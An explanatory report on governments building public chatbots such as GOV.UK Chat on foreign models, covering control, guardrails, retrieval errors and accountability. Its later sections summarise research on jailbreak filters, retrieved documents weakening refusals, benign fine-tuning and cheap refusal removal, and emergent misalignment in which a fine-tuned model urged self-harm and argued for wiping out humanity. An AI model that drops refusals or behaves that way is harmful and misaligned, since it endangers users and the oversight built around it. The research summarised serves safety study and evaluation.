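# Who is responsible when a government builds a public service on a foreign AI model

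## What does a government control when it builds on another company's model?

A government can offer the public an AI chatbot without training any AI itself. It pays a company to use a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to write replies to questions, and adds its own instructions, documents and checks. The company's model is the base model, and the company that trained it and controls its updates and licence is the model developer. Everything the public body adds is the public layer. Someone who asks the chatbot about a tax deadline sees only an answer under the government's name. If the answer is wrong, the fault may lie with either party or in a poor fit between the two parts.

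Nobody knows how many public services are built on another company's model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in their guide for governments, *Buy versus Build an LLM*, that states disclose the models they buy less often than the ones they build, and that many contracts stay confidential. Their examples of buying include a 12-month agreement between the Australian government and OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT.

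Britain's GOV.UK Chat is unusually well documented. The Government Digital Service, an agency within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built the chatbot to answer questions using guidance on the government's website. It started in 2023 on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. In May 2026 the agency opened it to all users of the GOV.UK phone app, which then had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

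### One question, from the phone to the answer

Suppose a parent types "How can I apply for free childcare?" into the app. The app is the interface, the part of the service that the person uses directly. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the agency describes three screens that new users must pass first. They cover what the tool is for, the chance of mistakes and the need to check sources, and the use of conversation data.

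Input filters then check the question before the model answers it. One rejects any question containing text that matches the typical patterns of phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. Another looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into writing something its rules forbid. According to the agency's technical notes, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, this second check is a request to the language model, which returns a pass or a fail. The model also sorts the question by intention (a greeting, a request for personal advice, a question about guidance) and picks a way of responding from a fixed set.

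The next layer is retrieval, software that finds passages in chosen documents and gives them to the model to answer from. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. The agency removes pages that are likely to hold personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which leaves about 100,000. It then splits these into about 700,000 passages. A small model made by Amazon turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It does the same to the parent's question, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system then ranks current and authoritative kinds of document higher, as the agency explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

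The base model receives the passages along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The instructions are to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, write in the house style, cite the pages used, and give a partial answer where the guidance doesn't provide a complete one. The agency also asks the model to ignore what it learned in training, but it cannot enforce this. The instruction doesn't remove anything from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the model needs those weights to write at all.

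The base model drafts a reply, and an output filter checks it against numbered rules covering, for example, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. If the draft passes, the parent gets an answer with links to its sources, on average 10.7 seconds after asking. The agency added the filter in 2024, after testers posing as attackers found problems that the agency did not think better instructions could fix. Its note *Output guardrails* (2024) records the decision.

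Claude screens and sorts a question, writes the answer and then checks it. The filters belong to the public layer, since the agency wrote their rules, but Claude applies those rules using judgement that comes from Anthropic's training. Changing the base model therefore changes how the rules are applied as well as how the answers are written.

### Three ways to reach a model

How much the public body controls depends on how it accesses the model. The quickest way is through the developer's own interface. The public body's software sends each question, the system prompt and the retrieved passages to the developer's servers and gets a reply. Lu and colleagues point out that the data then leave government networks and that the service relies on the developer for security and availability. The developer may also store the data. In June 2026 Anthropic set a minimum storage period of 30 days for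 prompts sent to its most capable models and the answers they return. Its terms for American government buyers require them to follow its usage policy and allow Anthropic to make reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

A cloud reseller runs models from several developers on its own servers. The British agency uses Bedrock, a service of this kind from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS copies the developer's software into accounts operated by AWS staff. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer cannot enter these accounts, so it cannot see customers' prompts or answers. On that basis, the agency assures users in its privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat (2025) that Anthropic has no access to their questions.

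A developer that cannot see the logs can still influence how they are handled. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since stopped this sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic within its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review it because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic also decides who can have an exemption. Earlier Claude models have no such condition, so a public body that upgrades may have to let more people read its citizens' questions.

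With an open-weight model, the public body downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented machines. It can also fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of data. Lu and colleagues say this approach gives full control over the adapted weights, but add that most models marketed as "open source" come without all the details of their training. The British agency tested open models. A product manager, replying to a reader of *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), wrote that the team had based its choice on accuracy at an acceptable speed.

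Control over each part divides roughly as follows. "All five" means the power to inspect, change, log, test and switch off.

| Part | Developer's own interface | Cloud reseller | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (all five) | Public body | Public body | Public body |
| Retrieval layer (all five) | Public body; the developer receives the passages | Public body; the reseller receives the passages | Public body |
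| System prompt (all five) | Public body; the developer receives the text | Public body; the reseller receives the text | Public body |
| Input and output filters (all five) | Public body, except for any model behind the filter | Public body, except for any model behind the filter | Public body, including any model behind the filter |
| Base model: inspect | Developer | Developer; the reseller holds a copy | Public body sees the weights, seldom the full training data |
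| Base model: change | Developer | Developer makes versions; the public body picks from those on offer | Public body |
| Base model: log | Public body and developer | Public body; for some models the reseller too | Public body |
| Base model: test | Public body from outside; developer from inside | Public body from outside; developer from inside | Public body, from outside and inside |
| Base model: switch off | Public body for its own service; developer for any customer | Public body for its own service; reseller for any customer | Public body; the developer cannot recall a copy |

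The top four rows hardly vary, because a public body writes its own instructions, selects its own documents and can take the service down whichever route it chooses. The routes differ in how much control they give over the base model. On either hosted route, a customer can do little more than choose a version, ask it questions and study the replies.

In the table, "inspect" refers to inspection by the public body, not by the public. The British agency publishes GOV.UK Chat's program code but keeps the prompts and some settings private. Its jailbreak tests had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, according to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025). An outside researcher trying to tell whether a bad answer came from the prompts or the model therefore can't read the prompts.

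### The official record of GOV.UK Chat

In October 2025 the agency published a transparency record for the service, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*. The record lists the AI Team in Products & Services as the responsible team and the Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. It lists Anthropic as the only third party, whose role was to advise on using its products and provide engineering support, without access to data. The agency says it does not train or alter the model.

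This division is slightly too simple. Amazon hosts the whole system and makes the model that powers the search, and Google supplies the software for analysing conversations, yet both companies appear only in the technical description. The agency also had help making the public layer. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in March 2026, told Parliament that the team had worked with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, to put the guardrails in place (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer).

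The agency tested the system with automatic scoring, in which a language model grades answers, and with human review and deliberate attacks. In the record, it admits two main risks, jailbreaking and inaccuracy. The outside testers found the system resilient to jailbreaking but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. To address inaccuracy, the agency relies on its testing, warnings and links. Under the heading of human review, it says that users can see the source pages and should check them. It provides no appeal because, it says, the tool makes no decisions.

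The agency later reported on its two pilots. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. The filters stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that the agency counted, though it could not count attempts that nobody noticed. These are the agency's own measurements of the finished service. The Government Digital Service credits the gain in accuracy to both its data scientists and better underlying models, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

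The record is now out of date. The agency wrote it for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which access would end. By August 2026, GOV.UK Chat was open to all users of the app, and the agency still called it experimental. The record also lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4, which AWS retired on 14 October 2026. Requests to that model now fail, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, so any answer a citizen gets today must come from a different model.

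### What "foreign" adds

Using a domestic company's closed model does not give a government access to the model's weights. The United States launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources, in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, as The News International reported in *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). American courts and the American legislature have authority over both an American agency and the American company that supplies its model. If the two blame each other, one legal system can compel both to produce documents.

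Britain has no such power over the company that trains Claude. Parliament can question a minister about GOV.UK Chat and can change the agency's duties by law, but the developer's home courts and regulators are American. The US government can also give the developer orders about security or exports, and a British department has no say in them. Anthropic has a company registered in Britain, whose number appears in the transparency record, so a claimant has an address for legal papers. That registration does not give Britain control over the American parent's decisions about the model.

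The agency also depended on Amazon's servers. It reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's Irish data centres, under a setting that lets Amazon process a request in any of six European regions, from Stockholm to Spain. A British parent's question could therefore go to an American company's machine in Sweden, running another American company's model, and the British government would present the answer as its own.

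### Four ways of answering for an answer

When people ask who "answers for" a chatbot, they may want an explanation, a correction, a penalty or compensation. Different parties may owe these.

The agency can explain a good deal about how an answer came about, because it stores questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months and knows its own instructions. It cannot inspect the model's weights. Anthropic can, but on Bedrock it has never seen the conversation. Neither party alone has everything a full explanation would need, partly because privacy protection keeps Anthropic out of the logs.

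The agency can mostly correct wrong answers itself, by improving a page, adding an instruction, tightening a filter or switching to another model. Retraining Claude is up to Anthropic. Even in the parts it controls, the agency doesn't make fixes for individual questions, because the service covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every change has to work across all of them. A parent who reports a wrong answer about childcare can hope for a general improvement later.

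Regulators and courts impose penalties according to an organisation's legal role, whether or not the victim is compensated. In data protection law, the decisive role is the controller, the body that decides how and why personal data is used. The department is the controller for GOV.UK Chat, and users can complain about it to the Information Commissioner. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to different roles, chiefly "provider" and "deployer", and what a public body adds to a model can affect which roles it holds.

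Each party has taken most care to pass on responsibility for compensation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for whatever users put into Bedrock and whatever comes out. The agency's terms for the GOV.UK app (2025) disclaim liability for losses, including lost benefits, except where the law forbids it, as with death or injury caused by negligence. The separate terms for GOV.UK Chat (2025) make users responsible for checking that the answers they receive are accurate.

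## How do instructions, document search and filters change a model's safety?

A language model writes by calculating what is likely to come next, based on all the text it has been given. A public body that cannot change the model's weights can still change that text through the system prompt and the retrieved passages, so the same weights can produce a different answer. A filter works outside this calculation and can only stop a question or a draft answer.

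Instructions, document search and filters don't remove what the model learned in training, including rules that have since changed and information that could help someone do harm. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it has its own risks. Safety in this section therefore means avoiding both false information that makes a citizen lose money or a benefit and help with requests that the model should refuse.

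### What models get wrong on their own

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, led a test of models with no public layer. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a model from the Chinese company Alibaba write 22,066 questions and answers from it. The questions imitate posts on online advice forums, and each comes from an invented person with an age, an income and a home region. The researchers tested 11 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot. They scored most models on 7,355 of these questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

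To score an answer, another model splits it into individual claims and checks each against the facts in the expected answer. Precision is the share of claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the expected answer has five facts and a model makes eight claims, six of them supported, then precision is 0.75, recall is capped at 1, and the score is 0.86.

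Average scores, which are not percentages of correct answers, ran from 0.75 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Median scores were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, which means most answers were good and a minority were very bad. The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 did so most often, on 1.4% of questions. On average, the models made between 5 and 17 more claims than the official answer contained.

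Recall counts supported claims rather than distinct facts, so an answer could score well by repeating one correct point while leaving out the exception that decides somebody's case. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, which did the checking, was also one of the models under test. These weaknesses make the ranking less reliable than the finding that models rarely abstain, which the researchers measured separately.

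The Open Data Institute published some of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which affects the deadline. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found similar faults when it questioned consumer chatbots over ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented old information as current.

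The Open Data Institute tested models without giving them official documents to answer from, so its scores don't show how accurate a service like GOV.UK Chat is. They do indicate how well a model can answer on its own when such a service's search finds nothing useful.

### Instructions are requests

A system prompt is just more text to the model, which the developer's training has taught it to follow to a greater or lesser degree. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) measured how closely models follow one common instruction, to answer only from the documents supplied. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.) They asked harmless factual questions but supplied five random, irrelevant paragraphs, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have got every question wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium got 28.8% right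 and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, which they could only have done by drawing on their training. GPT-4o got 2.9% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9%. All of these models are now old, but the spread shows that one model can follow the same system prompt instruction much more closely than another.

Even a small change in the instructions can affect accuracy. When Majithia and colleagues added three sample questions and answers to the prompt, six of the 11 models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. A public body that asks for short answers may lose correct information as well as unnecessary words.

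Telling a model which sources to trust had a limited effect in an Icelandic study. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded service at the University of Iceland, answers questions about the European Union, and its staff were preparing to relaunch it before a referendum in August 2026. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five experts objected to at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they checked, nearly always because they considered it untrustworthy or irrelevant. Listing trusted sites in the system prompt raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%.

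The vetted articles were a much firmer limit, because in that mode the search could return nothing else. GOV.UK Chat has both kinds of limit. Its software restricts the search to GOV.UK pages, but the model is only instructed to answer from them.

### Where grounding fails

Giving a model official text to work from makes its answers much more accurate. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open-weight models 1,000 harmless factual questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% with a passage containing the answer. When the researchers mixed in distracting passages and limited the useful ones, accuracy fell to between 20% and 33%. The benefit depends on the search finding the right text without many irrelevant passages.

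Sometimes there is no suitable text to find. Evrópuvefur's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they could not cover the events of 2026, and the experts marked some of them as out of date. When the articles were inadequate, the model declined to answer, which was useful.

An AI summary can also draw on an outdated page when a current one exists. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Di Tunno and Starr (2026) of Britain's Department for Business and Trade describe a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. The AI summary gave old fees for registering a company, £13 online or £40 by post, which had since risen to £100 and £124. The main GOV.UK page was correct, but the summary drew on a neglected page that happened to mention charities. The department then searched its guidance and found 150 pages that had no owner, had not been updated in five years and had fewer than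 11 views in that time. Often they had no owner because a predecessor department had published them.

That error came from Google's search engine, but GOV.UK Chat depends on the same website. The Government Digital Service ranks newer documents higher to reduce the risk. But it doesn't write most of the guidance, so a wrong answer can come from guidance written by a department that had no part in building the chatbot.

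A search can also miss a page that exists and is current. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a web search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Australia, Canada and the United States. Each question had eight options, and a model had to pick all the correct ones and no others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 78.3%. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The models did worse on questions about local government (56.7% on average) than on those about federal government (65.6%).

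The researchers looked for the cause of each failure by checking the search record and testing the model with the correct page supplied. They sorted failures into four kinds: the model never searched, the search missed the page, the model didn't base its answer on the page, or the model misunderstood the page. They attributed 72.1% of failures to retrieval. Models that searched more often didn't always score higher. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on almost every question and scored 51.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of them and scored 62.4%. These models searched the open web, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a service with its own index would perform.

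A chatbot can also find the right page and still answer wrongly. In May 2026, Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions, including whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back their winter heating payment. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the reply began with a plain "No". The £35,000 threshold applies to total income, so a person with other income might have to repay. The reply linked to the correct guidance and, further down, suggested checking the threshold. The Government Digital Service had given the chatbot the ability to ask clarifying questions, and one about other income would have helped.

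The chatbot also said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. An outside tester can't tell whether the search missed the relevant passage or the model misread it. LITRG thought the accuracy of the tax answers was below the 90% that the government reports for all topics, though LITRG's sample was much smaller.

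When the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, the model should decline, but it often guesses. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that every model it tested gave false answers in many of these cases. The models also answered a large share of these questions correctly from what they had learned in training. Forcing a model to abstain in all these cases would therefore prevent some correct answers as well as the false ones, so a public body has to decide how many citizens it will leave without an answer for each one it avoids misleading.

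Links to sources help only people who follow them, and their presence doesn't indicate quality. In the Icelandic test, the experts could not tell from an answer's fluency and relevance whether its sources were sound.

### What filters catch

Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot refused twice, once because it couldn't give advice. On the third attempt, it displayed a message that the response didn't meet the service's content guidelines, which means the output filter had blocked an answer the model had written. The false statement about the gifted house, however, had reached LITRG's tester. A filter that checks for advice, tone and personal data can let factual errors through even when it blocks useful answers.

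A public body that installs a ready-made filter adopts its maker's idea of harm, so which filter it chooses matters as much as whether it uses one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran the same answers through three filter models offered by companies and researchers. On questions about fraud and scams, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers as unsafe, while WildGuard, from the American research institute Allen AI, flagged 16.2%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged more than WildGuard, at 33% compared with 19%.

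Filters also slow down replies. Users want faster answers, so the Government Digital Service would like to display each answer while the model is still writing it, but says this would mean redesigning some of its safety checks.

### Why harmless documents can weaken refusals

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a public body might expect them to keep refusing when it adds a library of respectable documents. An and colleagues tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models: four versions of Llama, two of Mistral, Phi-3, Gemma, Zephyr, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched it. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

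Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently when given documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The number of harm categories in which it failed rose from seven to all 16. The researchers also separated cases where all the retrieved paragraphs were harmless from cases where at least one contained harmful material. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

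| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Some harmful material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe answers were far more likely when the search returned harmful documents, but this happened for only 5.3% of questions. Llama-3-8B answered 7.9% of the remaining questions unsafely, which accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of its 9.2% overall rate of unsafe answers. Removing the harmful documents from the library would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of its unsafe answers.

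In some of the examples that An and colleagues examined, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a text about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, despite being told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect this happens because safety training consists mostly of questions without documents. A request to summarise five documents would then look like a different task, so the model would be less likely to refuse, and once it began to answer it would draw on its training as well as the documents.

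Gemma's low figure, which made it seem resistant to the effect, is due more to poor reading of the documents than to caution, since it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser repeated the comparison with newer models and tighter control over the documents. They wrote harmful questions based on Wikipedia articles and tested 346 of them under four conditions: no documents, a set containing the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, and random articles. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. Harmless documents on the same topic can also weaken refusals, but the effect depends on the model. With these documents, the rate of unsafe answers rose clearly in Qwen-2.5 and slightly in Phi-4, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. Qwen-2.5's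 answer to a question about dispersing a chemical agent included a note that the documents lacked the information, but then gave steps anyway. Random articles made every model safer, so the extra length of the input can't by itself explain the increase in unsafe answers.

The random articles also showed a problem with counting refusals. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one violent request because the request was dangerous. When given articles on gardening, it refused because they didn't cover the subject, and that kind of refusal ends once someone adds a page that does.

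Neither study included the system prompts and filters of a working public service. The newer one also left out commercial models, because its questions would have broken the developers' terms of use, so it has no results for the kind of model behind GOV.UK Chat. Retrieval can also make a model harder to trick. Most of the jailbreaks that An and colleagues developed against Llama-3-8B without retrieval failed once the model was given documents. But retrieved text can carry hostile instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the service. A developer's safety results for the bare model are therefore a poor guide to the finished service, which may be more or less safe, and the public body is the one that can test the combination.

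### One wrong answer, two causes

Suppose a service answers a million questions a year. The following figures are invented. The search fails to find the right passage for 10% of questions, and 60% of the answers to those are wrong. When the search succeeds, 3% of answers are still wrong. The total error rate is

10% × 60% + 90% × 3% = 6% + 2.7% = 8.7%.

That makes 87,000 wrong answers, 60,000 of which began with a failed search. The public body built the search, so it might seem responsible for those, and the developer for the other 27,000.

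But a failed search leads to a false statement only if the model then guesses when it should abstain. If the public body halves its search failures to 5%, the error rate falls to 5.85%, or 58,500 wrong answers. If the search stays the same but the model abstains in half of the cases where it would have guessed wrongly, the rate falls to 5.7%, or 57,000. Either change prevents roughly 30,000 errors. Each of the 60,000 answers required both faults, so fixing either one would have prevented it.

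The developer isn't wholly responsible for the guess either. It trained the model in a way that made it prone to guess, but the public body chose that model, wrote the instruction about when to abstain and could have measured how often the model followed it. The developer also isn't responsible for all of the other 27,000, because some could come from an out-of-date page that the search found as designed.

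To trace a particular error, the public body can use Liu and colleagues' method of giving the model the correct passage and asking again. If the answer is now right, the model would not have made the mistake without the failed search. This test requires a record of what the search originally returned. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers, but a screenshot captures only the answer and its links, not the passages the model was given.

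## What does fine-tuning do to the developer's safety training?

The Government Digital Service does not change Claude's weights, so Anthropic's tests at least apply to the model inside GOV.UK Chat. Other public bodies retrain the model they start from, perhaps to improve its Polish or Tamil. Their citizens then use a model that its original developer has never tested.

### How retraining works

Fine-tuning needs a set of questions with sample answers. For each pair, the training software calculates how probable the model makes the sample answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Written out, it minimises

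L = −average of log π(y | x),

where x is a question, y is its sample answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. The formula has no term for refusals. If the data contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training holds the model's replies to such requests in place, and they can drift while the measured error keeps falling.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive in a large model. Many teams train an adapter instead, often with a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. If W is one of these tables and a is the list that enters it, the original model computes Wa. With an adapter, the result h is

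h = Wa + BAa.

W stays fixed, and training sets only the two thin tables A and B. In an example from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trained numbers than full fine-tuning.

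A small adapter can still change the model a lot. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and matrix B spreads those 8 across all 4,096 outgoing numbers, whatever the question is about. The team can restore the original model by removing the adapter, but while the adapter is in place, the model runs on the sum of the original weights and the adapter's.

Continued pretraining works on a much larger scale, training the model to predict the next word across billions of words, many of them in the national language. The team often starts from the developer's raw version, which has had no safety training, so the team has to teach the model when to refuse requests.

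### What well-meant data do to refusals

Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a chat model's safety training, though less than malicious data did. The models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are long out of date.

Fine-tuning can still weaken safety training in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models, mostly with adapters and only 1,600 training examples, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. After training on three sets of general or coding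 instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% when adapters were used and 53.5% to 84.4% after full fine-tuning.

The damage depended on the fine-tuning data. Two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers each raised compliance by a median of 22 points. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed it by a few points, although mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A public body's archive of enquiries and replies probably resembles the everyday instructions more than the exam questions. Results also varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. EU guidance uses the amount of computing to help decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties, but that amount poorly predicts how many refusals a model will lose.

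Fine-tuning on mathematics can also weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers started with a Llama 3 model that had been taught to refuse through an adapter, then trained the same adapter on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2%. This training was longer than in Cao and colleagues' test, and it overwrote the adapter weights that produced the refusals. A public body could undo its own safety training in the same way if it taught a model to refuse and then trained it on tax law.

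Two studies from Canada's National Research Council had different results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on everyday instructions and found a substantial rise in harmful answers every time. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested four models on a wider range of tasks with 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest was worse on average.

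Cao and colleagues trained for much less time, so they may have tested their models near the low point. They also counted compliance, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, marked as harmful. A model can comply with a bad request and still write something harmless. The classifier also made mistakes. Models trained on multiple-choice tests sometimes replied to a dangerous question with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. Fine-tuned models lose refusals often enough that a public body can expect it, but how much they lose is hard to predict from the model and data alone.

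Anyone who has the model's weights can also deliberately and cheaply remove most refusals, so the developer's safety training is only effective if the people who hold the weights choose to keep it.

### Why the refusals go

A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but no longer refuses. Cao and colleagues distinguished these explanations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful requests from each original model's internal states, then applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. A few steps later, just before the model begins its answer, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions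 that had lost refusals.

The information about harm was therefore still in the model, but its connection to refusing had weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, and argues that the weakened connection also explains why safety training can be recovered. A probe can show what information a model's states contain, but not whether the model uses it.

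*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Fine-tuning on thousands of sample answers that get straight to the point could then make a model less likely to open with a refusal. But solutions to mathematics problems also get straight to the point, and they mostly did little damage in Cao and colleagues' test, so this can't be the whole explanation. Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to everyday questions, and it ended up much less harmful than when it was trained on people's answers to the same questions. This suggests that the unfamiliar content or style of the new answers causes most of the damage.

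### When the training answers are bad

A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

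*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

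Other researchers have since produced the effect in many model families. They have used wrong advice in several fields, training that rewards cheating on a task, and even harmless facts that together imply a particular personality. A rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it, and for the table of weights in the earlier example, that would mean training 8,192 numbers.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model has already learned something like a bad character from human writing, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with experiments. It reports a pattern of internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common and that was present before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model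 that had not been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. Other explanations emphasize the intention implied by the data or the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

The effect also varies across questions and models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the original model's internal activity, before any narrow training. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and 13 datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, so a single score might not show the behaviour that matters most to a benefits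 office.

In the same study, comparison models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no emergent misalignment, which is the most reassuring result for a public body with honest intentions. A government is probably most at risk from an archive full of wrong advice, such as old replies based on rules that have changed. The experimental datasets were deliberately bad, so they don't show how many accidental errors an archive can contain before the model's wider behaviour suffers.

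### What the base passes on

Fine-tuning can remove behaviour that a public body wanted to keep and leave in place behaviour it never wanted, such as political restrictions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models by changing only the political details of otherwise identical requests. It argues that a restriction on the developer's servers affects only the developer's own service, whereas one in the weights is passed on to every copy and fine-tuned version. The experiments could not distinguish between these two kinds of restriction, but some of the differences in refusals also appeared among open-weight models.

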